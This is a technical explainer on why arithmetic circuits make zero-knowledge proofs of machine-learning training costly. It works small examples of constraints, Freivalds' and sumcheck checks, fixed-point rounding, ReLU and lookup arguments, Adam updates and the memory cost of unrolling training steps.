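# Why arithmetic circuits struggle to prove machine learning training, and what can be proved instead

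## What does a proof of training claim, and what is an arithmetic circuit?

A proof of training is a cryptographic proof that a machine learning model resulted from running a stated training algorithm on a stated dataset. A company might say that it trained a model only on licensed text, left out certain patients' records, or followed a procedure meant to protect the people in the data. Customers and regulators have to take such claims on trust because they can't see the data or the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) pointed out that these claims rest on reputation, and that a developer who wants to look compliant can falsify its reports. They were also concerned with countries that build militarily significant AI systems and may not believe each other's descriptions of them.

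An inspector could check the company's claim by training the model again from the same data and comparing the results. But the company would have to hand over its data and weights, and the inspector would need about as much computing power as the company used. Choi and colleagues reckon that a government that audited this way would have to spend as much on computing as all AI developers combined.

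A cryptographic proof would remove both obstacles. The company, as trainer (the "prover"), makes the proof once. An auditor (the "verifier") then checks it without seeing the data or the weights and without repeating the run. Choi and colleagues accepted that this works in principle but set it aside as impractically slow. Why it is slow depends on exactly what the trainer must prove and on the form in which proof systems accept a computation.

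### A training run as a loop

Training repeats the same step many times. Each step starts with the current weights and takes a batch, a small portion of the dataset. A forward pass runs the model on the batch and computes the loss, a single number for how wrong the outputs are. A backward pass computes the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. The update rule then moves the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Most modern methods also have an optimizer state, extra numbers such as running averages of past gradients, which the update rule carries from one step to the next.

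Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, write this for language models, in slightly simplified form, as

θ(t+1) = Opt( θ(t), ∇L(θ(t); x(t)), η(t), s(t) )

Here θ(t) stands for the weights before step t, x(t) for the batch, ∇L for the gradient of the loss, η(t) for the learning rate (how far the step moves) and s(t) for the optimizer state. A training step is a state transition that takes the current weights, optimizer state and a batch, and produces the weights and optimizer state for the next step. In principle, the initial weights, the data in their order and the hyperparameters (settings the trainer chooses beforehand, such as the learning rate, the batch size and the random seeds) together determine the final weights. The order of the data matters because each step builds on the weights the previous step produced.

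### What the trainer claims

*Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Garg, Goel and colleagues, 2023) formally defines the claim. The trainer asserts that it holds a model matching one commitment, that a dataset matches another, and that running the stated training algorithm on that dataset produces that model. The auditor receives the two commitments, the algorithm's specification (number of steps, architecture, learning rate, batch size and so on) and the proof.

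A commitment is a short value that fixes a piece of data without revealing it. The trainer can make one by putting the data and a random string through a cryptographic hash function, which turns an input of any length into, say, 256 bits. Nobody can feasibly find a second input with the same output, so the trainer cannot change the data afterwards. Without the random string, anyone who suspected a particular dataset could hash it and compare the result with the commitment.

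A Merkle root lets the trainer show that one record belongs to a dataset without opening the whole dataset, as a single hash would require. The trainer hashes every record, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash, the root, is left. To show that a record belongs under the root, the trainer supplies the neighbouring hash at each level, about 20 hashes for a million records, and the auditor recomputes the path up to the root. The trainer can also commit to the order in which the records are used. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) describes ZkAudit, a system in which the trainer commits to each data item and to a training order, proves the gradient steps, and publishes a commitment to the final weights.

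Garg and colleagues formally treat training as a function, model = C(data, rand), where rand is all the randomness the run uses, for instance to shuffle the records. A proof from an honest trainer must always pass. The proof must also be sound, which means that a cheating trainer with realistic computing power has only a negligible chance of getting the auditor to accept any model other than C(data, rand). The proof is zero-knowledge if it reveals nothing about the data or the model beyond the truth of the claim, meaning that a program with access to neither could produce a fake transcript that nobody can tell from a real one.

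When the commitments are hashes, soundness must assure the auditor that the trainer knows a suitable dataset, not only that one exists. The reference document from ZKProof (2022), a community effort to standardise zero-knowledge proofs, notes that if a hash function reaches every possible output, every hash has an input, so proving that one exists is superfluous. For the same reason, a proof that some suitable dataset exists behind a commitment could be nearly worthless. *ZKBoost* (2026), which deals with XGBoost, a method that builds models out of many decision trees, requires this knowledge in its definition, under which anyone who produces a valid proof must know the dataset and a model that the algorithm derives from it.

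Once the data, the algorithm and the final model are fixed, a trainer has little room to misreport the training. It might use records outside the committed dataset, skip steps to save money, change the learning rate halfway, or add updates on undisclosed data. The final weights would then almost certainly differ from those of the declared run, and the trainer could not produce a valid proof. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), which covers the further training of existing language models, similarly states that swapping in samples, skipping or reordering updates, or modifying hyperparameters makes some equation in the proof fail.

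The definition also leaves some things for the auditor to check by other means. A commitment fixes the dataset but doesn't show that the records in it are what the trainer says they are. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) excludes from its threat model a provider who freely chooses or forges the committed dataset, and describes this as consistent with the earlier literature on proofs of training. Garg and colleagues suggest that the auditor use the commitments to ask for a further proof that the dataset has some property, or that a deployed service answers with the committed model.

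Choi and colleagues observe that a trainer who may pick the initial weights can easily make a false history by declaring that the run began at the finished model. The history then omits any earlier training, on any data. The initial weights therefore have to be public or come from randomness that the trainer cannot steer. Garg and colleagues allow an auditor to generate this randomness.

A zero-knowledge proof of training does not hide the training procedure. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that the public checking algorithm essentially contains this procedure, which is often a trade secret.

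### Circuits, constraints and witnesses

To prove anything about a training algorithm, the trainer first has to write it in a form that a proof system can handle. The usual form is an arithmetic circuit, a computation using only additions and multiplications in a finite field.

A finite field is a number system with finitely many elements that supports addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. The simplest example is the integers modulo a prime p, where each result is replaced by its remainder after division by p. For example, 2·3² + 4 = 22, which is 5 modulo 17 (Thaler, 2022, *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge*). Division works because every element except zero has an inverse. Modulo 5, for instance, 3·2 = 6 = 1, so dividing by 3 means multiplying by 2. Negative numbers are represented by the upper half of the range, so −4 is 93 modulo 97. A finite field has no built-in notion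 of "larger than", rounding or a decimal point. Training needs all of these, so circuits have to imitate them, usually by storing real numbers as scaled integers and rounding after each multiplication.

A constraint is an equation that the values in the circuit must satisfy. In the common format that ZKProof sets out, every constraint has the form A·B − C = 0, where A, B and C are each a sum of variables, each multiplied by a constant. Multiplying two variables takes one constraint. Adding variables or multiplying them by known constants needs no extra constraint, because these operations fit inside A, B or C. People therefore compare circuits by counting constraints, as a rough measure of how much work a proof takes.

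Some of the values in the circuit are public, such as the commitments. The rest form the witness. *Proof systems*, a page in the documentation of the Zcash cryptocurrency, counts as witness every value that the prover supplies, including intermediate results as well as private inputs (some authors use the word for the private inputs alone). In the broader sense, the witness for a training run is very large, because it contains the dataset and the weights, as well as every intermediate output of the model, every gradient and every updated weight for each step of the run.

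### One training step by hand

Garg and colleagues work with logistic regression, a simple model that sorts records into two classes. Its update rule is

w(j) = w(j−1) − (a/B) · Xᵀ( f(X·w(j−1)) − y )

where X is a batch of B records, y holds their labels, a is the learning rate and f is a function that squeezes the output into the range from 0 to 1. With one feature per record, a batch of one record and no f, this shrinks to a step of linear regression with a single weight:

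w′ = w − lr · (w·x − y) · x

Take the integers modulo 97 as the field, a weight w = 3, a record with x = 2 and y = 10, and a learning rate lr = 2. The model predicts 6 where the label is 10, so the error is −4, and the new weight is 3 − 2·(−4)·2 = 19. (The weight that fits this record is 5. A learning rate of 2 overshoots badly, but whole numbers keep the arithmetic exact.) As a circuit, with a and g now standing for the two intermediate values, the step looks like this:

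| Constraint | What it computes | Values modulo 97 |
|---|---|---|
| w · x = a | the prediction | 3 · 2 = 6 |
| (a − y) · x = g | the gradient | 93 · 2 = 186 = 89 |
| lr · g = w − w′ | the update | 2 · 89 = 178 = 81, and 3 − 19 = −16 = 81 |

The two subtractions needed no constraints of their own. Because the learning rate is a public constant, a designer could also eliminate one constraint by merging the last two rows into (a − y) · (lr·x) = w − w′. Much of the engineering in this field involves similar reductions on a much larger scale.

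Suppose the trainer claims that the new weight is 23. The first two constraints still hold, but the third fails because its left side is 81 and its right side is 3 − 23 = −20 = 77. The trainer could make the third constraint hold by changing g to 87, since 2·87 = 174 = 77, but then the second fails because 93·2 is 89, not 87. Changing a to 5 would satisfy the second constraint but violate the first, since 3·2 is not 5.

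The trainer can still satisfy all three constraints with w′ = 23 by changing the label y from 10 to 11. No equation about the arithmetic can rule this out, because it is a correct step on a different record. The full circuit therefore also checks that w, x and y are the committed values, and a label of 11 does not match the committed dataset. Without that check, the trainer would only have shown that some record leads from 3 to 23.

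The next step starts from w′ instead of w, uses a new record, and repeats the same three constraints with new values. Because the output of one step is the input of the next, the prover cannot insert an extra update between them.

### How a short proof can cover a long computation

An auditor with all the values could check the constraints one at a time, but that would expose the data and take at least as long as the training. Proof systems use a random check instead, which Thaler illustrates with an example at the start of the textbook. Two people each hold a file of n characters and want to know whether the files are equal. They treat each file's characters as the coefficients of a polynomial of degree at most n, pick a random element r of a field with p elements, and compare the two polynomials only at r. Two different polynomials of degree at most n agree at no more than n points, so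 if the files differ, even in a single character, the comparison fails to detect this with probability at most n/p. For a million characters and a field of about 2¹²⁸ elements, that bound is roughly 1 in 2¹⁰⁸.

Many proof systems similarly encode a circuit's values as polynomials. One false value changes the polynomial almost everywhere, so checking it at a random point is very likely to reveal the error. The soundness error is the largest probability that a false claim is still accepted. It shrinks as the field grows, and Thaler gives 2⁻¹²⁸ as roughly the level needed in cryptography. A field of 97 elements would be far too small for this, and also too small to represent the numbers in the computation, since 49 would already wrap round to −48.

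A proof is succinct if it is much smaller than the computation it covers and much faster to check. Zcash uses the word for size alone, while Liang and colleagues also include checking time. The definition by Garg and colleagues is weaker than both. It requires the proof to grow more slowly than the running time of the training, but lets the auditor's work grow in proportion to that time, so checking a run that lasts months could still take a long time.

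Any such system has three costs, and it can usually lower one by raising another:

- **Prover time** is the time the trainer needs to make the proof, on top of the training itself.
- **Prover memory** is how much of the computation the trainer must hold at once while making it.
- **Verifier time and proof size** are what the auditor has to bear.

Garg and colleagues compare two families of proofs that trade prover time and memory against proof size. Succinct non-interactive proofs, or zk-SNARKs, consist of one very short message, but they estimate that making one takes at least a thousand times as long as the training, and most such systems need to hold every intermediate value in memory at once. In the other family, "MPC-in-the-head", the prover simulates a computation split among many imaginary parties, and the auditor inspects the records of a few of them. These proofs take far less work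 to make, but they are as large as the computation itself, so a proof for a big run would be too large to send over a network. Garg and colleagues combined the two approaches for logistic regression, and their prover still needed over an hour for a run that takes about one second. Judging a speed-up in prover time therefore also requires knowing how memory use and proof size changed.

### Why inference is easier to prove

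Many published systems instead prove inference, meaning that a committed model gave a certain output for a certain input. This is simpler because the weights stay fixed, and the circuit contains one forward pass and a check that the weights match their commitment. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares this circuit with one for training, which has to check the commitments to the data and labels, run the model, compute the loss, derive the gradients, update the weights, and then repeat the process. As Liang and colleagues put it, each step adds a forward pass, a backward pass and an update to what the trainer must prove, so the proving time grows with the length of the run. A proof of inference involves no loop of training steps. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, August 2026), another survey,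 adds that training is often randomised and calls it "orders of magnitude more complex" than inference. Even for inference by large language models, it describes the available proof systems as early-stage infrastructure.

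## What does one training step cost inside a circuit?

The step worked by hand above had one weight and three constraints. A neural network has millions of weights, arranged in layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, then applies a non-linear function to every resulting number. Without that function, a stack of layers would be equivalent to a single matrix. A circuit can express the multiplications directly, but each layer contains an enormous number of them. The circuit has no direct way to express the non-linear function, and it also has to prove every rounding that ordinary hardware would perform automatically.

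Part of the slowdown arises before any cryptography. Garg and colleagues' one-second logistic regression run takes about 11.5 seconds over the 128-bit finite field their proof requires, because processors have built-in arithmetic for 64-bit floating-point numbers but not for such fields.

### Three matrix products per layer

*zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023), a proof system for neural network training, lists the products that a fully connected layer needs. Here X is the layer's input (one row per record in the batch), W is its weights, Z is its output before the non-linear function, and G is the gradient of the loss with respect to the variable in its subscript.

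- Z = X·W is the forward pass.
- G_X = G_Z·Wᵀ carries the gradient back to the previous layer.
- G_W = Xᵀ·G_Z is the gradient for the layer's own weights.

The hidden layers in their experiments have 1,024 inputs and 1,024 outputs. With a batch of 64, Z has 64 × 1,024 entries, and each is a sum of 1,024 products, so computing Z takes 67,108,864 multiplications. The two backward products combine the same three dimensions in a different order, so each takes the same number, and all three products together take 201,326,592.

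A naive circuit with one constraint per multiplication needs about 201 million constraints for one layer in one training step. The whole test network, with eight hidden layers, 3,072 inputs and 10 outputs, needs about 1.8 billion per step. The network has about 10 million weights, which is tiny by current standards.

The naive circuit for one step of the small network would be about seventy times larger than the largest single-inference circuit examined in *Sound Debloating of Redundant Checks in Zero-Knowledge Machine-Learning Circuits* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). That circuit had 25.3 million constraints, and its proof took 9,545 seconds of processor time. The paper's constraint format is more flexible, so the numbers are not strictly comparable.

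### Checking a product without recomputing it

The trainer already has the product from the training run, so the circuit only has to check it, which takes far fewer multiplications. Freivalds' test, from 1977, picks a random vector r and compares X(Wr) with Zr, so it never multiplies two matrices. For the layer above, Wr takes 1,048,576 multiplications, and the other two matrix-vector products take 65,536 each. The total is 1,179,648, about 57 times fewer than the full product needs. For square matrices of size n, *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) counts three matrix-vector products, so the work grows with n² instead of n³.

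In a small example modulo 97, X has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and W has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product Z has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). With r = (3, 5), Wr is (45, 61), and X(Wr) is (167, 379), or (70, 88) modulo 97. Zr is the same. If the trainer changes the 50 to 51, the second entry of Zr becomes 93 instead of 88, and the test fails. The changed entry is multiplied only by the second entry of r, so the test misses the change only if that entry is 0, which has a 1 in 97 chance.

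The same argument works for any error, as *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) shows. Let E = Z − XW be the error matrix. If the product is wrong, some row e of E has a non-zero entry e_j, and the test can pass only if e·r = 0. With the other entries of r fixed, exactly one value of r_j solves that equation. A random r_j equals that value with probability 1/p, which is negligible in a 254-bit field.

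The random vector r must be chosen after the trainer has committed to the matrices. A trainer who knew r beforehand could add any error matrix E with E·r = 0 and still pass the check. In a proof without interaction, the trainer derives r by hashing the commitments, so changing a matrix also changes r.

The saving also depends on the batch. *Maverick* (2026), which deals with inference, points out that the test gains nothing for a matrix times a single vector, since the check then costs as much as the product. For a layer 1,024 wide, a batch of 64 gives the factor of 57 and a batch of one gives none. (In a language model every token is a row of X, so even one text provides many rows.)

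Most recent systems for large models use the sumcheck protocol instead, which reduces the whole product to a claim about one number. The idea is to apply random weights from both sides:

aᵀZb = (aᵀX)·(Wb)

The left side is a single number, and the right side is the inner product of two vectors of length 1,024. For two rows, the weights are 1 − u and u, where u is random. For four rows, they are the products (1 − u₁)(1 − u₂), (1 − u₁)u₂, u₁(1 − u₂) and u₁u₂. Each doubling of the number of rows adds one random number, so ten random numbers determine 1,024 weights. The weighted sum of a matrix's entries is the value, at a random point, of a polynomial that encodes the matrix (its "multilinear extension"). A polynomial commitment lets the trainer prove this value without revealing the matrix.

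In the small example, let the auditor pick u = 2 for the rows and v = 3 for the columns. The weights are a = (−1, 2) and b = (−2, 3), so aᵀX = (5, 6) and Wb = (8, 10). Their inner product is 5·8 + 6·10 = 100, and aᵀZb is also 100. To prove the sum, the trainer draws a line through each pair of entries, 5 + t and 8 + 2t, and sends the product of the two lines:

g(t) = (5 + t)(8 + 2t) = 2t² + 18t + 40

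The auditor checks that g(0) + g(1) = 40 + 60 = 100 and then picks a random t, say 4. The auditor then checks that g(4) = 144 equals 9·16, where 9 and 16 are the values of the committed X and W at the random point. These equalities also hold modulo 97. A trainer who had put 51 into Z would have to justify a total of 106 and send a different quadratic. Two different quadratics agree at no more than two points, so a random t exposes the false entry with probability at least 95/97.

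Each round of this kind halves the length of the vectors, so vectors of 1,024 entries take ten rounds, with a few numbers sent in each. The trainer's main work is computing aᵀX and Wb, which again takes about 1.1 million multiplications. *Time-Optimal Interactive Proofs for Circuit Evaluation* (2013) describes a special-purpose protocol for matrix products in which the prover's running time is optimal up to constant factors.

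The trainer still has to commit to the matrices, which puts each entry through far slower cryptographic arithmetic. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used sumcheck for every matrix product in fine-tuning language models and measured the commitment time separately. For one step on a single text, the proof took 122 seconds and the commitments took 156 seconds for a model with 3 billion parameters. For the slowest model, with 13 billion parameters, the proof took 249 seconds and the commitments took 554.

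Matrix products are therefore impractical in a naive circuit but manageable with these methods, because the work grows with the number of matrix entries rather than the number of multiplications. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* still lists the products inside attention (the part of a language model that relates tokens to each other) among its main sources of work, along with the non-linear functions and the optimizer.

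### Rounding

Circuits store real numbers as scaled integers, called fixed-point numbers. With 8 fractional bits, the scale is 2⁸ = 256, so 1.5 becomes 384 and 0.25 becomes 64. Their product, 24,576, represents 0.375 at a scale of 256², because each factor was scaled by 256. To return to the normal scale, the trainer divides by 256 and gets 96, which is 0.375 × 256.

The circuit cannot divide and discard the remainder. Field division is exact, and it turns a fraction into some enormous field element. The trainer therefore supplies a quotient q and a remainder rem, and the circuit checks

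24,576 = 256·q + rem

The equation holds with q = 96 and rem = 0, but it also holds with q = 1,000 and rem = −231,424, which would make 1.5 × 0.25 equal to about 3.9. The circuit therefore also needs a range check to prove that rem lies between 0 and 255. It also has to limit the size of q. Otherwise the trainer could pick rem = 1 and set q to 24,575 divided by 256 in the field, a huge number that satisfies the equation. When the division is not exact, the circuit drops the remainder. For example, 0.3 becomes 77, and 384·77 = 29,568 = 256·115 + 128, so the circuit's answer for 1.5 × 0.3 is 115/256, or about 0.449.

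In a simple range check, the trainer supplies the bits of the number. Each bit b needs the constraint b·(b − 1) = 0, which only 0 and 1 satisfy, and the bits times their powers of two must add up to the number. This takes 8 constraints for the remainder and another 32 for the quotient q if it may have 32 bits. Rounding the product takes about forty times as many constraints as computing it.

Designers therefore round as rarely as they can. A circuit can add up the 1,024 products that make up an entry of Z at the double scale and round only the sum. The example layer's three matrix products still have 1,179,648 entries in total, most of them in G_W. Rounding them at 40 constraints each takes about 47 million constraints, while Freivalds' test on all three products takes about 3.5 million multiplications.

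A circuit can leave out the rounding for only a limited number of multiplications. With 8 fractional bits, each multiplication raises the scale by a factor of 2⁸. After 31 successive multiplications the scale is 2²⁵⁶, which is more than a 254-bit field can hold, and the numbers wrap round. With 16 fractional bits, which Sun and colleagues use, this happens at the fifteenth multiplication. Their network has nine weight matrices in a row, so it would exceed the limit during the backward pass of its first training step. Some proof systems use 64-bit or 32-bit fields, as *ZKTorch* (Chen, Tang and Kang, 2025) mentions, and these allow far fewer multiplications.

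Garg and colleagues avoid the problem by keeping the arithmetic in circuits and doing the rounding outside them. Their proof rests partly on a simulated multi-party computation, in which imaginary parties hold a number in shares. To truncate the number, the parties reveal only its sum with a random mask and then cancel the low bits locally.

Designers are also tempted to leave out range checks, because many are redundant. Compilers build circuits from ready-made parts, and each part includes every check it might need on its own. For instance, a ReLU (discussed below) may check that its output lies in one range, and the next layer then checks that the same number lies in a narrower one. Xue and colleagues wrote a program that removes such checks only when the remaining constraints imply them. On average, it removed 25.5% of the constraints (at most 48.7%) and cut proving time by a third.

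Judging by eye which checks to remove is dangerous. If x + y = 10 and both numbers must lie between 0 and 10, a designer can safely drop one range check, because it follows from the other and the equation. Dropping both allows x = −5 and y = 15. Xue and colleagues note that attackers have used missing constraints like these to forge transactions in deployed systems.

### ReLU and its derivative

The simplest common non-linear function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. A processor can do this with one comparison, but an arithmetic circuit has no comparison operation and has to work out the sign from the number's bits. In the usual binary form for signed numbers, the top bit counts negatively, so the four-bit number 1101 is −8 + 4 + 1 = −3. The top bit is 1 for negative numbers and 0 otherwise, so the output is (1 − top bit) times the input. A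 32-bit number needs 32 constraints to force each bit to be 0 or 1, one multiplication, and a check that the bits add up to the input.

ReLU also has a role in the backward pass. Its slope is 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones, so it lets the gradient through or blocks it, depending on the same sign. Sun and colleagues built zkReLU around this fact. The trainer supplies two extra values for each input Z, an absolute value Z′ and a sign S, which is 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones. With A for the output of the ReLU, and a random r from the auditor, a single equation covers both passes:

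(Z − Z′·(2S − 1)) + (A − Z′·S)·r + (G_Z − G_A·S)·r² = 0

Because r is random, the equation has only a negligible probability of holding unless all three brackets are zero. Suppose Z = −3 and the incoming gradient is G_A = 5. An honest prover sets Z′ = 3 and S = 0. The first bracket is then −3 − 3·(−1) = 0. Setting the other two to zero gives A = 0 and G_Z = 0, which are the output and gradient that ReLU produces for an input of −3.

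The equation alone does not stop a cheating trainer from setting Z′ = −3 and S = 1. The first bracket is again zero, but now A = −3 and G_Z = 5, as if the ReLU were not there. So Z′ needs a range check that keeps it non-negative and small. Setting Z′ = 1 and S = −1 would pass that check and still give −3 in the first bracket, with an output of −1. The circuit must therefore also prove that S is 0 or 1.

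In the full protocol, Sun and colleagues combine this with rounding, since Z comes out of a matrix product at the double scale. The rounded Z, the rounded gradient and both remainders must all be bounded, so the trainer commits to every bit of Z and G_A. zkReLU therefore still relies on bit decomposition, but it uses one set of bits for the rounding, the range checks and the sign, and reuses the sign in the backward pass. Their 32-bit numbers with 16 fractional bits take 48 bits each before rounding. The example layer therefore needs 2 × 65,536 × 48, or about 6.3 million, committed bits for an operation that takes a graphics processor almost no work.

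Committing to every ReLU's inputs and outputs also separates the layers from each other. Sun and colleagues use this separation to prove many layers and steps together.

### Lookup tables for smoother functions

ReLU is easier to express in a circuit than most activation functions. Language models mostly use smooth variants of it, such as GELU and SwiGLU. They also use softmax, which turns a row of scores into probabilities. These functions contain exponentials, which no short sequence of additions and multiplications can compute exactly. Early work on verifiable training replaced such functions with polynomials or with squaring, but this changes the model.

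A lookup argument avoids the calculation. Before the proof, both parties agree on a table with every possible input and the correct output. The trainer then proves that each pair of input and output in the witness is a row of the table. The auditor supplies a random number α, and each pair becomes one number, input + α·output. With a further random number β, the whole check comes down to one equation, which Liao and colleagues take over from earlier work on language model inference:

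Σ 1/(β + sᵢ) = Σ mⱼ/(β + tⱼ)

Here the sᵢ are the trainer's pairs, the tⱼ are the rows of the table, and mⱼ is how often the trainer used row j. Suppose a ReLU table covers the inputs from −4 to 3, and the trainer claims −3 → 0 twice and 2 → 2 once. Both sides then equal 2/(β − 3) + 1/(β + 2 + 2α). If one claim were −3 → 1 instead, the left side would contain the term 1/(β − 3 + α), which no row of the table can match.

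A lookup takes about the same amount of work for any function, so a GELU is no harder than a ReLU. The auditor must know that the table is correct, so Liang and colleagues have the auditor recompute it. Large tables are a problem because, with this equation, the trainer's work grows with the number of rows as well as the number of lookups, and a table for 32-bit inputs would have 4.3 billion rows. Chen and colleagues use a different lookup argument, called cq, whose proving time does not depend on the table's size, but somebody still has to build the table.

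One remedy is to round the input first. For SwiGLU, Liao and colleagues split each input into a coarse value and a residue. They use three lookups to prove that the coarse value and the output form a row of the function's table, that the coarse value and the residue together give the input, and that the residue is no larger than half a rounding step. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* instead approximates GELU with straight lines between selected points stored in a table, and uses range checks to show that each input belongs to the right line.

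Softmax needs more work because each output depends on the whole row. The probability for score zᵢ is e^zᵢ divided by the sum of all the exponentials. Liao and colleagues avoid the division by subtracting the logarithm of that sum from every score, which makes the exponential of each shifted score equal to its probability. They then split each shifted score into digits, because the exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials. For instance, 515 = 2·256 + 3, so e^−515 = e^−512 · e^−3. Two tables with 256 rows each can then replace one with 65,536. Their experiments use five digits, each with its own table of 2¹⁶ rows, because the scores need very fine resolution.

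The trainer must prove that the digits combine to give the score, that each digit's exponential matches the entry in its table, and that the exponentials are multiplied correctly. A wrong shift could pass all three checks, so the circuit also has to check that the probabilities in each row add up to 1, within rounding error. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* includes this check.

The backward pass then needs the slope of each function. The slope of SwiGLU is another curve, so Liao and colleagues repeat the three lookups with a second table. Softmax is easier because its backward pass needs no new exponentials, only multiplications and more rounding. If p is the row of probabilities and g is the incoming gradient, the outgoing gradient is pᵢ·(gᵢ − Σ pⱼgⱼ).

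### Square roots and division in the optimizer

Plain gradient descent costs one multiplication and one rounding per weight. Language models usually train with Adam or its variant AdamW, which adapt the size of the step to each weight. *Guarded Compression of Adam Optimizer State with Shared-Gradient Bounds* (2026) sets out the standard equations, with g for the gradient of one weight w:

- m ← β₁·m + (1 − β₁)·g, a running average of the gradient
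- v ← β₂·v + (1 − β₂)·g², a running average of its square
- w ← w − η·m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

The hats mark a correction that depends only on the step number, η is the learning rate, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The correction adds little computation. *VeilTune* (2026), which runs Adam in fixed-point arithmetic for secure computation rather than for a proof, includes it in public constants.

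The square root and the division are harder. A circuit can check both without computing them. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) does so for a normalisation layer, which also divides by a square root. The trainer supplies a whole number s as the root of v, and the circuit checks that

s² ≤ v < (s + 1)²

For v = 30 the only answer is s = 5, since 25 ≤ 30 < 36. A division such as 17/5 becomes 17 = 5·3 + 2, with a proof that the remainder 2 is at least 0 and less than 5. Each inequality is a range check, because a circuit proves that one number is at least as large as another by showing that their difference is small and non-negative. The root and the division take two range checks each, and the roundings of m, g², v and the final step add at least four more.

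The bigger problem is how often Adam's update runs. In the example, a layer applies its non-linear function once per output for each record, or 65,536 times. Adam's update runs once per weight, or 1,048,576 times, which is sixteen times as often. At eight range checks per weight, one layer needs more than eight million checks. A larger batch doesn't increase this number, so the optimizer's share of the work is largest when the batch is small.

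Adam is also sensitive to precision. A gradient of 0.0001 has a square of 0.00000001, while the smallest positive number with 20 fractional bits is about 0.000001. The square rounds to zero, v stays at zero, and Adam divides by ε alone. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* generally recommends 12 to 16 fractional bits but says larger models may need 20 to keep AdamW stable. *VeilTune* multiplies the gradients by a scaling factor before squaring them and range-checks both running averages at every step. More fractional bits mean longer remainders and larger range checks in the rest of the circuit.

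Existing systems mostly avoid proving the full computation. Liao and colleagues prove plain gradient descent. Liang and colleagues leave the backward pass and the optimizer out of their proof and prove a property of the finished model. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* does include AdamW, using a lookup table for the reciprocal square root, but only for a small set of added weights. It uses LoRA, which freezes the original weight matrix and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it. With a thickness ("rank") of 8, a layer of 1,024 by 1,024 has 16,384 trainable weights instead of about a million. Such proofs are practical largely because most of the model stays untrained, and even then the AdamW updates remain among the most demanding parts to prove.

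### Constraint counts in recent systems

Papers on sumcheck-based training systems report proving times rather than constraint counts, so the best recent counts come from inference. Xue and colleagues compiled several small networks with ezkl, a general-purpose compiler, and measured the circuits before and after removing redundant checks. Each row covers a single inference, and the times are processor times from before the redundant checks were removed.

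| Network | Constraints | Time to prove | Constraints removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-MLP (handwritten digits) | 416,500 | 174 seconds | 3.2% |
| LeNet-5 (handwritten digits) | 2.2 million | 298 seconds | 15.9% |
| BERT-tiny (one-layer language model) | 10.2 million | 4,783 seconds | 24.9% |
| PTB-LSTM (recurrent language model) | 16.2 million | 7.6 hours | 11.5% |
| MobileNet-v2 (images) | 25.3 million | 9,545 seconds | 22.8% |

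The constraint count is only a rough measure of proving time. In the table, PTB-LSTM has fewer constraints than MobileNet-v2 but took almost three times as long to prove. With another compiler, zkml, the digit network MNIST-MLP had only 6,300 constraints, yet its proof took 569 seconds instead of 174. The proof system in these tests, halo2, arranges the witness in a table, and its proving time depends mostly on the number of columns and of distinct lookup arguments. Removing constraints speeds it up only when a whole column or lookup argument disappears. This happened often enough on BERT-tiny that removing a quarter of the constraints cut proving time by 72.8%, while removing nearly as large a share on MobileNet-v2 reduced it by only 4.1%.

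## Why does repeating the step make the proof harder?

Arithmetic circuits have no loops. To prove a run of T steps in one piece, the trainer has to "unroll" the training loop by copying the circuit for one step T times and connecting the outputs of each copy (the new weights and optimizer state) to the inputs of the next. For the eight-layer network that Sun and colleagues used, the naive circuit has about 1.8 billion constraints per step, or about 5.6 trillion over 3,125 steps. That is still a short run, covering the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures, four times in batches of 64.

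Repeating the step makes the proof harder mainly because the prover needs more memory and, in one widely used family of protocols, because the proof gets larger and takes longer to check. The prover's work also grows in proportion to the number of steps, T, or slightly faster in systems that use Fourier transforms. But training time grows in proportion to T too, so the ratio between the two barely changes. If one step takes a thousand times as long to prove as to compute, the whole run also takes about a thousand times as long to prove.

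### Memory

A conventional prover holds the whole trace, meaning every value the computation produced, in memory at once. According to Garg and colleagues, the trainer has to finish the training, then load all the intermediate values and run an operation such as a fast Fourier transform over them. The transform turns the values into a polynomial whose coefficients each depend on every value. The trainer also can't discard the values after committing to them, because the random challenge comes only after the commitment, and answering it means going over the same values again.

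For example, in a network with 10 million weights, one copy of the weights takes 320 MB, because a field element of about 254 bits fills 32 bytes. Each step produces a new copy, so 3,125 steps produce 1 TB, more than twelve times what an 80 GB graphics processor (GPU) can hold. The gradients take another 1 TB. At a batch size of 64, zkReLU's bit decomposition of the values around the ReLUs yields about 50 million bits per step for the eight hidden layers. A prover that stored each bit as a full field element would need another 1.6 GB per step, or 5 TB for the run. A smaller field reduces storage only by a constant factor. With 64-bit elements, the weights alone would still take 250 GB.

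The problem is older than proofs of training. *Verifiable Computation with Massively Parallel Interactive Proofs* (2012) describes a prover that must store the value of every gate in the circuit, and reports that circuits with tens of millions of gates were already too large to fit on a GPU of the time.

### Circuit depth and the GKR protocol

That prover used GKR, a protocol that Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum published in 2008. Many current systems for large models also build on it. GKR arranges the circuit in layers, with the output at the top and the inputs at the bottom. Each gate adds or multiplies two values from the layer below. The auditor starts with the trainer's claim about the output, and a sumcheck turns it into a claim about the next layer down. This repeats until the claim concerns only the inputs, which the auditor can check against their commitments. GKR is attractive because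 the trainer never has to commit to the values in the layers between.

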